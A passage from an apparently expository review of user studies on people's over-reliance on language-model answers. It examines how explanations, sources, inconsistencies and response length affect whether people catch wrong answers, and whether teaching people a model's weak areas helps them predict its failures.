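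Explanations mainly moved the threshold, c, making people more willing to accept whatever the model had answered. They raised c by about 0.25, whether or not the response had sources, and chance could explain the small changes in d′. Agreement with correct answers rose from 67.2% to 78.2%, and agreement with wrong answers rose from 78.2% to 82.8%. Explanations would therefore seem helpful to someone who looked only at correct answers and harmful to someone who looked only at wrong ones.

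Sources improved discrimination but hardly changed the threshold. Without an explanation, they raised d′ by 0.49, more than chance would easily explain. With an explanation, they raised it by 0.27, which could be due to chance. Kim and colleagues assigned sources at random, so their experiment directly tested the overall benefit.

It's less clear how the sources helped. Of the 308 participants, 189 never clicked on one. People caught 37.0% of wrong answers when they clicked, 24.2% when they had sources but didn't click, and 19.5% when there were no sources. The people who clicked may have been more careful or more suspicious to begin with. When there was no explanation, participants spent half a minute longer on wrong answers that came with sources, so the extra time may have helped. The links led to real pages that were mostly accurate, and Kim and colleagues warn that bad sources might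 only make a response look more trustworthy.

The evidence on inconsistencies is weaker, because Kim and colleagues didn't assign them. Three of their 12 explanations for wrong answers happened to contradict themselves, including the one about Brazil. Participants rejected 30.3% of the wrong answers with inconsistent explanations and 16.7% of those with consistent ones, but the three questions may have been easier. Since none of the explanations for correct answers were inconsistent, the experiment also can't show whether a contradiction would make people reject a correct answer.

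Friedman and colleagues asked 24 professionals to judge 15 responses that GPT-5 wrote to critical-thinking problems in August 2025. Each of the seven wrong responses had a planted error, a false conclusion that contradicted the sound reasoning before it. One participant remarked that "the breakdown seems fine but then there is a switch at the end". A reader could catch such an error by comparing the last line with the rest, but that wouldn't reveal a natural error whose reasoning leads to the wrong conclusion.

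Their finding about length looks large but is based on very few errors. The researchers sorted existing responses into thirds by word count instead of writing each response in three lengths, which left only two or three wrong responses in each third on average. If catch rates vary between errors with a standard deviation of 25 percentage points, as in the earlier example on choosing questions, the choice of errors alone gives the difference between two such groups a margin of about ±45 points. The medium responses beat the short ones by 30 points and the long ones by 24. One or two obvious errors among the medium responses could have produced the whole pattern.

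The result therefore doesn't overturn that of Steyvers and colleagues, who deliberately varied the length of explanations and found that longer ones raised confidence without improving discrimination. "Short" also refers to different lengths in the two studies. Friedman and colleagues' responses ranged from 42 to 150 words, whereas Steyvers and colleagues' shortest versions had about nine. A medium length might still be best for responses that readers have to check step by step, but that is a conjecture. Testing it would require showing different people short, medium and long versions of the same correct and wrong responses.

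### Teaching people where a model fails

Another way to reduce over-reliance is to teach people which kinds of question a model often gets wrong. Mozannar and colleagues (2023) grouped questions that a model often got wrong, had software describe each group, and taught people the descriptions. Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025) write in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right* that these lessons improved people's accuracy when they classified images with an AI system's help, but not when they answered MMLU exam questions with GPT-3.5, a very old model.

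Stringham and colleagues reused the questions and descriptions from the exam part but changed the measure. They asked 20 people whether they would use the AI for each of 20 questions, would not, or were uncertain. After the lesson, participants answered the same questions again, and 18 of the 20 people were better at predicting when the AI would fail. The average improvement was large compared with the differences between participants (0.88 standard deviations).

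The two results can both be true, because someone may know that a model is unreliable on a question and still have no better answer. Stringham and colleagues treat a group of questions as worth teaching about if the model gets at least a third of them wrong, so it may still get up to two thirds right. Bowman and colleagues' participants answered 57% of MMLU questions correctly on their own. If people with that accuracy learned to recognise every question in a group at the cut-off, and stopped using the model for them, their accuracy on those questions would fall from 67% to 57%.

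But a higher prediction score doesn't prove that people learned which questions were risky. Suppose the model is right on 14 of 20 questions, and a participant would use it for a random half of them. She makes 10 correct predictions on average. If the lesson only makes her more willing to use the model, so she picks it at random for 80% of the questions, her average rises to 12.4. To rule this out, Stringham and colleagues would have to report predictions separately for the questions the model got right and the ones it got wrong.

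Their results by subject leave the question open. They added questions that matched none of the taught descriptions, and accuracy on those rose from 0% to 63%. Participants may have sensibly inferred that the model could handle anything the lesson didn't warn about, or they may have become more willing to use it in general. Accuracy fell on some other subjects, for instance from 64% to 12% on moral scenarios. No comparison group answered the questions twice without a lesson, so some of the overall gain could come from thinking about the same questions a second time.

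Stringham and colleagues tested some other explanations for Mozannar and colleagues' null result. One was that the model's errors followed no pattern that people could learn, but GPT-3.5 had clear weak areas on MMLU, including every mathematics subject they examined. Another was that the software had described the weak areas badly. On a scale from 1 to 5 for how well the descriptions matched known weak areas, Mozannar and colleagues' method averaged at most 3.25, while asking a language model to describe the errors scored up to 4.47. Poor descriptions may have limited the benefit, but Stringham and colleagues' participants still did better on the new measure when given the original descriptions.

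The change of measure is a good explanation for the remaining conflict, but Stringham and colleagues didn't test it directly, because their participants never answered the exam questions with the model's help. The participants may also have been unusual, because the researchers recruited doctoral students in language technology and their friends after a pilot with online workers went badly. Even with rewritten instructions, the researchers trusted only two of six workers to have understood the task.

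Participants in this study also saw no answers to judge, so their results show how well they predicted failure from a question, not how well they would notice a wrong answer. A single experiment could measure all three outcomes in the same people. Participants would first predict whether the model will get a question right, then see its answer and judge it, and finally give their own. A randomly chosen half would have the lesson beforehand. If the lesson improved their predictions and judgments but not their own final answers, lack of knowledge would be the likely obstacle. If it improved only the predictions, people would have learned which questions the model tends to get wrong without getting better at telling right answers from wrong ones.
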